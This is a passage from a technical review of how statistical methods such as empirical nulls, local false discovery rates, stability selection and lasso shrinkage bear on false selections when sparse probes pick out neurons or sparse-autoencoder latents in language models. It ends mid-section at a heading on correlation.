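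3. Fit a parabola a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² to log f at the points within 1.5 units of δ₀.
4. Calculate σ₀ = 1/√(−2a₂).

Comparing the histogram's height one unit from its peak with its height at the peak gives a quick visual check of σ₀. The ratio should be about 61% if σ₀ is 1, and about 80% if σ₀ is 1.5. The fitted null can also be narrower than N(0,1), which matters for lasso statistics because their tails are thinner.

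More familiar measures of spread overestimate the spread of the null distribution because candidates with real effects widen the tails. In the HIV study, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles is 1.47, compared with 1.20 from the central fit.

### Can the fit absorb real signal?

A wide centre might come from real candidates with modest z-values instead of a faulty theoretical null. The empirical null would then hide discoveries. Efron calculated the most that a given share of real candidates could distort the fit, whatever their true means, if each z-value is normal with standard deviation 1 around its own true mean.

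| Share of candidates that are real | Largest possible σ₀ | Largest possible shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 1.22 | 0.27 |

If at most 10% of candidates are real, they can hardly affect the fitted null distribution. Nearly 30% of the drug–site pairs would have to be real to produce the observed standard deviation of 1.20. In the 10,000-latent example, 5% of the latents are real, which is too few to produce a standard deviation of 1.5.

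This defence works only when real candidates are rare. Cai (2008), in a *Comment* on Efron's work, objects that the central fit and two related methods all rely on this condition. Without it, he argues, their estimates generally do not converge to the true null, however many candidates there are. He adds that one of the methods seems quite sensitive to the range of z-values that the analyst treats as central. Real candidates may not be rare in searches for SAE latents, because under the marginal definition a latent counts as real if it has any association with the label. A broad property such as sentiment could be weakly associated with a large share of a layer's latents.

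Identifiability is also a problem, because the same histogram can fit more than one division into null and real candidates. Efron's analysis of the HIV data, for example, fits a model in which 60.8% of the pairs have a true mean of zero, 28.6% have small true means (−1.8, −1.1 or 2.4), and 10.6% have large ones, at least 4.9 away from zero. If the small effects count as discoveries, the null is N(0,1) and about 174 of the 444 pairs are real. If they don't, the null is the mixture of zero and small effects. This mixture is close to a normal distribution with mean −0.34 and standard deviation 1.19, which is almost exactly the empirical null.

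He concludes that the choice of null depends on which effects the researcher wants to find. He calls candidates "interesting" or "uninteresting" instead of "significant" or "nonsignificant", because a genuine effect can be too small to be worth following up. With enough patients, all 174 pairs with nonzero means (39.2% of the total) would become statistically significant, but a screening study that returned that many leads would be of little use. An empirical-null local fdr is therefore the probability that a candidate belongs to the uninteresting majority, which may include candidates with weak but genuine associations.

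### How correlation changes the width of the null

Correlation between candidates can make the null histogram too wide or too narrow even when each null z-value follows N(0,1) exactly. The average of z² over all null candidates measures the histogram's spread around zero, and its expected value is 1. If two normal z-values have correlation ρ, their squares have covariance 2ρ². With many candidates, the variance of the average is therefore about 2α², where α² is the average of ρ² over all pairs. If α is not close to zero, the average in a single study can be far from 1.

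In *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing* (2007), Efron gives an approximate formula for the null density in one data set:

f₀(z) ≈ φ(z) × [1 + A(z² − 1)/√2]

Here φ is the density of N(0,1), and A is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation α that takes one value in each data set. The density in the formula has variance 1 + √2 A. The histogram has too few z-values near zero and too many in the tails when A is positive, and the reverse when A is negative. Negative correlations have the same effect as positive ones because only ρ² matters. The formula assumes the correlations average about zero. If their average is positive, the centre of the histogram also moves from one data set to the next.

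If α is 0.1 in the 10,000-latent example, the variance of the null z-values has a standard deviation of 0.14 across studies, so the variance could plausibly be from 0.72 to 1.28. At the low end, about 2 null latents have z-values of 3 or more, and at the high end, about 38 do. The share of null latents among those selected ranges from under 1% to 13%, although its average is close to the 4.9% calculated for independent latents.

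Shuffling labels preserves the correlations between candidates, so the histograms from separate shuffles vary in width about as much as the real one could. But researchers usually pool the shuffles, and the pooled histogram is again close to N(0,1), whether the null in the actual data set is wide or narrow. They can estimate the actual null's width from the centre of the actual histogram, which is another argument for the empirical null.

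Methods that model effect sizes, such as Stephens's ashr, have the same problem, because a null histogram widened by correlation looks like many small real effects. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) warns that correlations can grossly distort these methods' estimates, and develops a method of this kind that allows for unknown correlations.

### Do latents in one layer meet the weak-dependence condition?

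Proofs that local fdr estimates become accurate as the number of candidates grows usually assume weak dependence. Let F̂(t) be the share of candidates with p-values at or below t in the actual data, and let F̄(t) be the expected share. The condition is that the largest gap between the two,

max over t of |F̂(t) − F̄(t)|,

shrinks to zero as the number of candidates grows. Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis (2026), in *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values*, use it to prove a result about the support line procedure. With many candidates and some smoothness conditions, the local fdr at the procedure's cutoff is at most the chosen level ℓ, apart from an error that vanishes. They leave open whether the probability that the last selection is null also stays below ℓ under dependence.

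Small groups of near-duplicates do not violate the condition. If 10,000 latents were 1,000 groups of ten identical copies, with no correlation between groups, α would be only about 0.03. Influences shared by the whole layer are more harmful. Suppose every pair of null z-values has the same correlation ρ, because each is the sum of a shared part √ρ U and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The null histogram is then centred on √ρ U instead of zero, however many candidates are added. Text length or topic could be a shared influence of this kind.

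A rough calculation suggests that neurons and latents in one layer do not strictly meet the condition. If candidates are linear functions of d activations, their average squared correlation is at least 1/d, however many candidates there are. With 512 activations, α is at least 0.044, and the variance of the null histogram has a standard deviation of at least 0.06, which is small enough to ignore. If the activations vary mostly along about 20 directions, α rises to about 0.22 and the standard deviation to about 0.3. SAE latents are not linear, because the encoder sets most of them to zero, and two latents that seldom fire on the same text have a correlation near zero. A researcher can check a layer by measuring α directly, since the z-values of two null latents are about as correlated as their activations.

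Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the condition altogether. In *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, they prove that dependence does not matter if the researcher knows how the null test statistics are distributed in the actual data set. That distribution and the number of null candidates determine exactly how many null candidates pass any cutoff. Dividing that count by the number of selections gives the false discovery proportion itself, not just its expected value.

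That distribution is hard to estimate. Zheng and colleagues split the subjects into five parts and calculate five statistics for each gene. They then look for two classes of genes such that, within each class, a gene's statistic in one part is unrelated to its statistics in the others. In simulations with 1,000 genes, 200 of them real, and equal correlations from 0.2 to 0.8, their method's average false discovery proportion stayed close to the target of 20%, while Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure was too cautious. In another simulation, where even the null genes differed somewhat between patients and controls, the false discovery proportion of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure rose well above 20%, while the new method's remained close to the target.

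In each of these simulations, all the real genes had the same effect size. In a probing study, latents with stronger links to sentiment would probably have higher statistics in all five parts. The statistics would then be related within the real class, which would violate the method's main assumption.

### Tokens from the same document

Correlation between observations is a different problem from correlation between candidates. Correlated observations make each z-value too large on average, because the standard error is calculated as if they were independent.

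Efron's second example compares 3,226 genes in the tumours of seven women with one breast cancer mutation and eight with another. With the theoretical null, 35 genes have a local fdr below 0.1. But the centre of the histogram has a standard deviation of 1.58, and with the empirical null no gene has a local fdr below 0.9. Efron traced part of the problem to the measurements from the eight women. After he subtracted each gene's average, correlations between independent measurements would have been about −0.14. The actual measurements formed two blocks of four, with higher correlations inside each block and lower ones between blocks.

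Tokens from one document share an author and a subject, so a latent's activations on them tend to be similar. Suppose that each document has b tokens, that all of them carry the document's label, and that a latent's activations on any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the document's average activation is then 1 + (b − 1)r times what it would be for independent tokens. If the researcher treats tokens as independent, null z-values have a standard deviation of

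√(1 + (b − 1)r)

With 100 tokens per document, a correlation of only 0.013 raises the standard deviation to 1.5, as in the example at the start of this section. Shuffling labels token by token would hide the problem because it breaks up the documents.

The simplest solution is to average each latent's activations over a document and treat the document as one observation, or to shuffle the labels of whole documents. An empirical null is a weaker remedy because it corrects only the typical width, and r differs between latents. A latent for cooking may stay active throughout a document, while one for commas does not, so the cooking latent needs a wider null.

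### Trivial effects in large samples

Activation data are easy to collect, so a researcher can compute z-values from millions of tokens. The z-value of any fixed effect grows with the square root of the sample size, so with enough tokens every nonzero association becomes significant.

Efron considers a search in which 99% of candidates have tiny true means, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1% have a true mean of 5. With 10,000 times as much data, the true means grow 100 times, so the z-values of the trivial candidates have a standard deviation of about 10, and those of the important ones are near 500. About three quarters of the trivial candidates then have z-values beyond ±3 and look significant under the theoretical null, and that share approaches 100% as the data grow further. The empirical null widens with the trivial effects, so using it still identifies only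 the important 1%.

The example has a wide gap between trivial and important effects. If effect sizes in a layer vary continuously, the empirical null still sets a boundary, but the boundary depends on the other latents' effect sizes. A latent moderately associated with sentiment would stand out in a layer where few others are, but not where many are. A researcher who cares about absolute size could instead choose in advance the smallest association worth reporting and test whether each latent's association exceeds it.

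### Latents that rarely fire

So far, every candidate has had the same null, but SAE latents differ greatly in how often they fire. Suppose 2,000 of 4,000 sentences are positive, and a latent fires on only 5 of the 4,000. The strongest possible evidence is that all five have the same label. This happens by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, so no exact two-sided test can give a smaller p-value. If the latent fires equally strongly on all five, the usual normal approximation gives a z-value of 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025, which is too small. A latent must fire on at least 15 sentences before an exact p-value can fall below 0.0001.

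So failing to select such a latent is not evidence that it is unrelated to the label. Including thousands of these latents in the search also distorts the results for others. Their test statistics cannot reach the tails, so a null distribution that treats them as if they could will overestimate the number of false selections there.

Zhu and colleagues study a possible remedy for tests that are too coarse. They compare each candidate's statistic with the shuffled values of all candidates, not only its own. With 10,000 candidates, the smallest possible p-value can be 10,000 times smaller. These p-values are valid only on average, so they may be too small for some null candidates if they are too large for others.

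A related method averages the candidates' null distributions directly. In a simulation with 2,000 tests, five observations per test and 99% null candidates, the support line procedure found 79% of the real effects of one size with this method and 3% with ordinary t-tests. About 10% of the weakest selections were null, as intended, compared with more than half under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. For independent candidates and a target of ℓ, Zhu and colleagues prove that the probability that the weakest selection is null is at most ℓ/(1 − γ), where γ is the largest chance that any one null candidate has a p-value of ℓ or less. If γ is 0.2, a target of 10% guarantees a probability of at most 12.5%, but if γ is close to 1 there is almost no guarantee.

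Their main result for shuffled data requires every candidate's statistic to take the same number of distinct values, each equally often. Latents with different firing rates do not meet this requirement, although a variant of the method allows sample sizes to differ. Pooling keeps the number of possible shuffles from limiting the p-value, but it cannot add evidence to a sample of five sentences.

### Pooling candidates with different nulls

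Latents that fire frequently provide more data, so trivial effects and dependence between tokens can widen their null. In *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, Cai and Sun find a similar pattern across 7,867 California schools. Each school's z-value compares the mathematics scores of its richer and poorer students, and the empirical null is much wider for large schools than for small and medium ones.

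A single null for such a mixture is wrong for every group. Suppose half the null latents have z-values from N(0,1) and the other half from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At z = 3, the null density is 0.0044 for the first half, 0.065 for the second, and 0.035 for the two pooled. The pooled null therefore overstates the number of null latents there by a factor of nearly eight in the first half and understates it by almost half in the second. The local fdrs may be calibrated over all latents and still be badly wrong for both groups. Cai and Sun conclude that pooling makes sense only when all groups share the same null.

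Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, analyses z-values for 15,443 brain locations from scans of six dyslexic children and six others. Across the whole brain, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure with q = 0.1 selects 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. When he analyses the halves separately, it selects 281 in the front and none in the back.

These analyses use the theoretical null. An empirical null removes most of the front half's apparent advantage because it allows for the upward shift of the front's z-values relative to the back's. The shift is largest in a band towards the front, and when he fitted a separate empirical null to the 1,956 locations in that band, none were significant. He could not tell whether the scanner or a real difference between the groups of children caused the shift, but in either case the locations with the largest z-values in the band did not stand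 out from their neighbours.

Analyzing the two halves separately need not increase the overall false discovery rate. If 10% of the selections in each half are null, 10% of the combined selections are null too. By contrast, two Bonferroni corrections at 5%, one for each half, would roughly double the chance of at least one false selection.

A separate analysis does need enough candidates. Efron estimates that an FDR estimate has a standard deviation of about 30% of its value when the researcher expects ten selections. If the cutoff admits 1% of candidates, this requires about 1,000 of them. For smaller classes he uses a formula that connects the local fdr in class A to the one for all candidates:

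fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × Pr(A | null, z) / Pr(A | z)

Bayes' rule converts the local fdr from the full search into the local fdr for a subgroup of candidates at the same z-value. For example, suppose a latent at z = 3 has a local fdr of 17% in the full search. If, at that z-value, latents whose descriptions mention emotion make up 5% of the null latents but 20% of all latents, the local fdr for an emotion latent is 17% × 5/20, or about 4%.

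The researcher can estimate Pr(A | z) with a logistic regression of class membership on z. Pr(A | null, z) is harder to estimate, but it is the same at every z if the class has the same null distribution as the other candidates. In that case, Pr(A | z) should be flat near z = 0, where almost all candidates are null, and the researcher can check this. In a study of 10,100 genes, the standard analysis selected only one. Efron applied the formula to 40 genes already known to be activated by the gene p53, and six of them had a local fdr below 0.1.

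Cai and Sun assume that the researcher sets the groups before the analysis, using outside information. Grouping latents after looking at their z-values would put together null latents whose z-values are extreme by chance, and make them look real. Cai and Sun calculate each candidate's local fdr from its own group's π₀, f₀ and f, then rank all candidates in a single list. They show that, for the same overall FDR, this misses fewer real candidates than pooling all candidates or requiring the same FDR in each group.

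### Local fdrs that depend on firing rate

Firing rate is continuous, so any division into groups is somewhat arbitrary. Efron suggests giving each candidate a weight that falls gradually with its distance from the candidate of interest. For a latent that fires on 1% of sentences, latents that fire on 0.9% would count almost fully and those that fire on 20% would count very little. The estimated FDR is the weighted number of null candidates expected beyond the cutoff, divided by the weighted number of candidates observed there.

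*Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* uses a similar weighting to estimate the whole surface

fdr(z, x) = π₀(x) f₀(z) / f(z | x)

where x could be the firing rate. In two of its simulations, real effects tend to be negative when x is low and positive when x is high. Methods that assumed the same distribution of real effects at every x often selected candidates whose z-values had the wrong sign for their x, and the new method avoided this.

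However, f₀ in this formula does not depend on x, so the method can estimate only one empirical null for all candidates. It can account for frequently firing latents being more likely to be real, but not for their null being wider. A researcher who used firing rate as x would first have to put the latents on a common scale, for example by shuffling the labels of whole documents and converting each latent's statistic to a z-value using its own shuffled values. This would correct for dependence between tokens, but not for trivial effects, because the shuffled data do not contain them. To account for those, the researcher would still need to fit an empirical null within each range of firing rates.

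## How sparse probes choose features and where false selections enter

The estimates in the previous two sections need a z-value for every candidate feature, but a sparse probe usually gives only a list of k features and one score for how well they predict the label together. We can infer little from this score about how many of the k features are null, which depends on how the probe chose them.

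### Ranking neurons and choosing k

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models, the largest with 524,288 neurons. They probed for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech or a person's occupation. For each property, model and layer, they took four steps:

1. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples.
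2. Score those neurons with a ranking rule and keep the best k.
3. Fit a logistic regression on the k neurons.
4. Calculate its F1 score on held-out text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds).

Trying every subset is impractical because there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from 1,024. Most ranking rules therefore score neurons one at a time. The simplest is the mean difference, which step 1 uses. The F-statistic also divides by the variation within classes. With two classes, it equals the square of the t-statistic, so it ranks neurons by the absolute size of their z-values. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between activation and label.

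Two other rules consider neurons jointly. One fits a logistic regression with the lasso's L1 penalty and ranks neurons by the size of their coefficients. The other runs an exact search for the best subset of size k and can prove that no better one exists. This search is so slow that Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only 50 neurons at a time, with a one-minute limit that it often reached.

| Ranking rule | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
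|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

These are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each. The joint rules do slightly better with eight neurons, probably because they avoid choosing several neurons that carry the same information. Even eight random neurons reach 0.755, though they were drawn only from the 1,024 that had passed the first step. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) finds that probes on very small random sets of neurons can detect grammatical sentences, although neurons chosen by the lasso do better, and their lead grows as the sets shrink. If so many neurons carry some information about a property,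 few are null under the marginal definition, and the assumption that real candidates are rare becomes doubtful.

The mean difference has a weakness that these scores do not show. If a null candidate's activations have standard deviation s, the difference between its class averages is due to chance and has standard deviation

s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the classes. A null latent whose activations vary ten times as much as another's gets chance differences ten times as large, so it is more likely to reach the top of the list. The F-statistic removes this advantage. The two rules performed equally well on neurons, but SAE latents can differ more in scale and firing rate. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the unscaled difference, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) still follows their rule.

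Researchers choose k to suit their purpose. Gurnee and colleagues used k = 1 to locate individual neurons, and lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how many neurons a property needs. When a property needs several neurons, the score doesn't show whether it is spread across polysemantic neurons or combines simpler properties, as "living female soccer player" combines three.

A fixed k also doesn't depend on how many real features exist. In the 10,000-latent example, which has 500 real latents, the 128 latents with the highest z-values include about one null latent. If only 20 latents were real, the top 128 would include about 113 null ones.

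### Sparse probes on SAE latents

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes/no tasks and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, using its activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the top 16 or 128 latents, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

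With many SAEs and settings to choose from, some SAE probe would probably beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and only then measured its test AUC. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, this process chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

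One apparent success depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation across all tokens beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use every token, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that more favourable studies need not contradict these results, because they differ in how they combine tokens, which latents they select and which baselines they use.

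*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new type of SAE that beats existing ones on the sparse-probing test in SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks, but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds a similar gap between SAEs and ordinary probes on artificial activations built from known features. Probes trained directly on these activations reach an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reaches about 0.88.

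Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary by chance by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE. With one-latent probes, SAEBench's original five-dataset test can't reliably distinguish two SAEs whose accuracies differ by less than 0.035. With the 113 tasks, that threshold falls to 0.004. The 113-task version was the most reliable benchmark he tested, but it still ranked similar SAEs inconsistently. When he trained four variants of one design three times each and scored them with 16-latent probes, a different variant came first each time.

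All these comparisons measure the accuracy of whole probes. None of them estimates how many of the selected latents are null.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

A probe's accuracy depends on which features it receives and how well it uses them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated these two effects by pairing each ranking of neurons with different probes. They predicted grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, using neurons from a multilingual version of the language model BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer.

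One study compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added neurons one at a time, based on the performance of a probe that assumes activations are normally distributed. The third used the difference in mean activation between classes and needed no probe. The study also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random order.

In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could outperform the other probe with its own best ranking. The normal-distribution probe sometimes succeeded by memorising each word's label and sometimes failed because the activations were far from normal, and neither result is evidence of how good the ranking was.

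To compare feature rankings, a researcher should keep the probe fixed. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe was more accurate on small sets of neurons selected by the competing method than on small sets selected by its own ranking.

They then tested whether the model uses the selected neurons. They shifted the neurons' activations towards the average for a different attribute value, such as plural instead of singular, and counted a success when the model's output changed in that attribute but remained a form of the same word. For grammatical number in Spanish at the last layer, this succeeded 40% of the time with 80 neurons from the mean-difference ranking and 23% of the time with 150 neurons from the linear probe's ranking. The mean-difference ranking had usually come last in the probing tests, so the ranking that gives the most accurate probe may not have the fewest null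 features under the causal definition.

### What held-out accuracy shows about individual features

If a probe predicts the labels of new texts much better than chance, at least one of its features is related to the label. The others may still be null, because null features add little error. In a linear regression on n texts, each null feature raises the expected squared error by about 1/n of the noise variance. If the search selected the feature because its z-value was 3 by chance, the increase is about nine times as large, because it grows with z². With 1,024 training texts, adding seven such features to one strong feature would raise the squared error by about 6%, which a researcher who saw only the probe's high accuracy would not notice.

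Correlated features cause a different problem, because one can replace another with little loss of accuracy. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined a claim that a few neurons detect when a model is making up an answer. They fitted an L1 probe to all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B. On biomedical questions, the probe selected eight neurons and reached an AUC of 0.974 on held-out answers.

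All eight selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected, as did 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe to resampled data, the average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either one) was between 0.45 and 0.69. They also fitted a probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of choosing one. Its top neurons included at most a quarter of the original neurons.

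Under the marginal definition, a neuron and its substitutes can all be genuine, so this instability does not mean that the selected neurons are null. It does undermine the claim that these particular neurons are the ones that matter. Gurnee and colleagues note a related limitation, that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons because they duplicate ones it has already selected. They suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again.

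A feature can also predict well on held-out texts for a reason unrelated to the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that collection, AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts with a space. The held-out texts came from the same collection, so they had the same difference.

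### Why winning scores are too high

Selecting features for their high scores makes those scores misleading. Suppose a researcher has 50 positive and 50 negative texts and 10,000 independent latents, all null. The AUC of each latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The best of the 10,000 will be nearly four standard deviations above 0.5, with an AUC of about 0.72, even though its expected AUC on new texts is 0.5.

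Selection inflates the scores of real features too. In the 10,000-latent example, the 263 latents with z-values of 3 or more have an average z-value of 3.77. If the researcher repeated the study with new texts, the same latents would average 2.85. The average would fall from about 3.3 to zero for the 13 null latents and from 3.8 to 3 for the 250 real ones.

A held-out test removes this bias only if the researcher makes every choice before looking at the held-out data. Gurnee and colleagues choose the best layer by its held-out F1 score and then report that same score, so the reported figure is slightly too high.

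### Using new data

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the features on one part of the data and testing them on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) selects latents this way, then refits and scores the probe on separate events. Guo and colleagues choose their latents on 7,063 prompts and measure intervention effects on 1,755 others.

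*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trains SAEs on two Pythia models and matches each latent to the token whose frequency rises most, relative to its usual frequency, right after the latent fires. It then tests these matches by removing the latent's contribution and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting that token in particular. Of the most strongly matched latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were similarly active. The strong matches therefore carried real information, but more than half failed the causal test.

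Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose the researcher in the 10,000-latent example uses half the texts to choose latents and the other half to test them. The real latents' z-values average 2.12 in each half, down from 3. If latents need a z-value of at least 2 in the first half to be tested in the second, 274 real latents and 216 null ones qualify. A local fdr cutoff of 0.2 in the second half selects 191 of the real latents and 12 of the null ones. The same cutoff in a single analysis of all the data selects 261 real latents and 15 null ones.

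The split, like a shuffle of the labels, must keep whole documents together. A different random split would give a somewhat different list of selected features.

### Correcting for the selection on the same data

Selective inference uses all the data for both steps but changes the null distribution. It asks how extreme a score is among null candidates that would also have passed the selection. If a researcher reports latents with z-values of 3 or more, the corrected p-value of a latent with z-value z is

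Pr(Z ≥ z) / Pr(Z ≥ 3)

where Z follows N(0,1). For z = 3.5, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0002, but the corrected one is 0.17. At z = 4.5, the corrected p-value is 0.0025.

With a fixed penalty and normal noise, the outcomes y for which the lasso selects a particular set of features with particular coefficient signs form a region bounded by flat surfaces. Within that region, the estimate of a coefficient follows a normal distribution cut off at limits we can calculate, which gives exact p-values.

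The main drawback is again lower power, since a feature that only just qualified provides little evidence beyond the fact that it qualified. The method also requires a mathematical description of the whole selection process. If the researcher tried several layers, or dropped a latent because its description looked odd, the calculation should include those choices too, but this is rarely possible.

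### Keeping features that are selected repeatedly

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced, repeats the search on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that most of the searches select. If each search selects q of p candidates on average, and the researcher keeps those selected in at least a share τ of the searches, the expected number of null features kept is at most

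q² / ((2τ − 1) p)

This bound assumes that every null candidate is equally likely to be selected, and that the search does better than random guessing.

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) use a similar procedure. For each of six text generators, they fitted an L1 probe 15 times to 9,216 candidate neurons and kept those selected at least 12 times. This left 45 to 62 neurons for each generator, out of 91 to 146 selected at least once. Probes restricted to these neurons were 86.5–97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5–98.8% for probes on all 9,216.

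The formula does not apply here, because Blicharz and Grunwald trained each probe on 80% of the texts instead of half. Any two probes therefore shared at least about three quarters of their training texts, and a chance pattern in those texts could make a null neuron look stable. If the formula did apply, it would allow only about one null neuron on each list, since each fit selected between 58 and 85 neurons on average.

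Stability selection can also reject genuine features. If two latents carry the same signal equally well, the lasso may choose each about half the time, so neither will reach an 80% threshold. Stability also doesn't rule out features that reflect quirks in how the data were collected. For example, a latent that fires on final full stops would be selected from almost any half of Kantamneni and colleagues' AI-writing data.

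### Why local fdrs need no further correction

A local fdr calculated from all the candidates accounts for the search if the model of the z-values is right. A latent at z = 3.5 in the 10,000-latent example has a local fdr of 4.5%, whether the researcher chose it in advance or because its z-value was high. The selective p-value of 0.17 is a different probability, that of a null latent scoring at least 3.5 given that it passed the cutoff. The local fdr also uses the evidence from the other latents, which shows that real ones greatly outnumber null ones at that value.

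The same density f can correct inflated scores. If each z-value is normal with standard deviation 1 around a true mean, Tweedie's formula gives the expected true mean of a candidate with z-value z:

z + d/dz log f(z)

At z = 3.5 in the example, this is 2.87. Latents with high z-values are rarer than those with slightly lower ones, so the slope of log f is negative and the formula lowers the score.

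Both calculations need the z-values of the candidates that the search rejected. Gurnee and colleagues' first step discards all but 1,024 neurons in each layer, and a list of the top 128 latents leaves out almost all the others. Only the tail of the histogram remains, and researchers can't tell from it how wide the null distribution is or how many candidates are null. A researcher who wants local fdrs should therefore calculate and save every z-value before filtering. None of the probing studies above reports local fdrs.

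These local fdrs apply to candidates tested one at a time, under the marginal definition. A lasso probe selects candidates jointly, so a different version, the mfdr, is used for it.

### Why the lasso mixes real and null features

In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Weijie Su, Małgorzata Bogdan and Emmanuel Candès show that the lasso makes false selections even when all the candidate features are independent and the effects are strong. Correlation, the usual explanation, is therefore not the only cause. When the candidates are independent, the marginal and fully conditional definitions of a null feature agree, so it is clear which selections are false.

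The simulation had 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features. The first 200 features had a coefficient of 4, the other 800 had a coefficient of zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. These effects are so strong that ordinary least squares almost always ranks all 200 real features above all the null ones.

In one run of the lasso with 200 real features, nine null features had entered by the time half of the real ones had, so 8% of the selections were false. When the last real feature entered, the false share was 19%, compared with an average of 15% at that point over 100 runs. On average, the first null feature entered after only 32 real ones.

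Their theorem shows that no choice of penalty avoids this. It covers large problems in which the candidates are independent and normal, a fixed fraction of them is real, and the number of observations grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Each share of the real features found has a minimum false discovery proportion, and with probability approaching one, the lasso does not fall below that minimum by more than a negligible amount anywhere on its path. The minimum rises with the share of real features found. It applies even if there is no noise, the effects are arbitrarily large and the researcher chooses the penalty after seeing the data.

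For a problem of the simulation's size, the formula gives a minimum share of false selections of about 2% when half of the real features have been selected and about 15% when all have. The simulated run was well above 2% at the halfway point because the minimum describes the most favourable mix of effects, in which some are very strong and the rest very weak. In that mix, weak real features take up places on the list without counting as false.

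### How shrinkage creates noise

The lasso makes false selections because it penalizes the size of coefficients. The penalty makes the coefficients of selected features too small, so part of their effect stays in the residual, the part of the outcome that the model has not explained. If a real coefficient is 4 and the lasso estimates it as 1, three quarters of the effect stays in the residual. This leftover signal acts as noise for null features, and some of them will correlate with it by chance.

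The argument has three steps:

1. When about half of the real features have entered, the penalty λ is about as large as the real effects. Each selected coefficient is too small by an amount of the same order as λ.
2. With many real features, these errors add up. A null feature's chance covariance with the residual then has a standard deviation proportional to λ.
3. A feature enters when its covariance with the residual reaches λ. A fixed fraction of the null features therefore gets in.

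Stronger effects do not help, because λ and the leftover signal grow with them. The same problem affects L1-penalized logistic regression, the usual sparse probe. Refitting the selected features without the penalty corrects their coefficients but does not remove the null features already selected.

Exact subset selection avoids the problem by penalising the number of features instead of the size of their coefficients. It minimises

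‖y − Xβ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero coefficients)

The selected coefficients are ordinary least-squares estimates, so once all the real features are selected, the residual contains none of their effects. Su, Bogdan and Candès prove that, in the limit of large effects, the method selects every real feature and no null ones if all real effects have the same size and there are fewer real features than observations.

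It is also far too slow for thousands of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues' version still shrinks coefficients because it includes an L2 penalty, which they often had to set fairly high for the search to finish.

Ranking features one at a time also produces false selections, because the other real features then act as noise. In the simulation, a cutoff that admits half of the real features would also admit about 19 null ones, or 16% of the list. But the z-values from such a ranking account for this noise, so researchers can use local fdrs to see the risk. A feature exactly at that cutoff would have a local fdr of about 24%.

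The lasso does better when few features are real. With 1,000 observations, 1,000 candidates and very strong effects, null features usually did not enter much before the lasso had found all the real ones, unless more than about 72 features were real. That limit is lower with fewer observations. With 250 observations and 18 real features, an average of 13.4% of the selections were null by the time the lasso had found all 18. A probe for a broad property such as sentiment, trained on a few hundred texts, is therefore more prone to false selections than a probe for one phrase trained on many thousands.

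### What correlation adds

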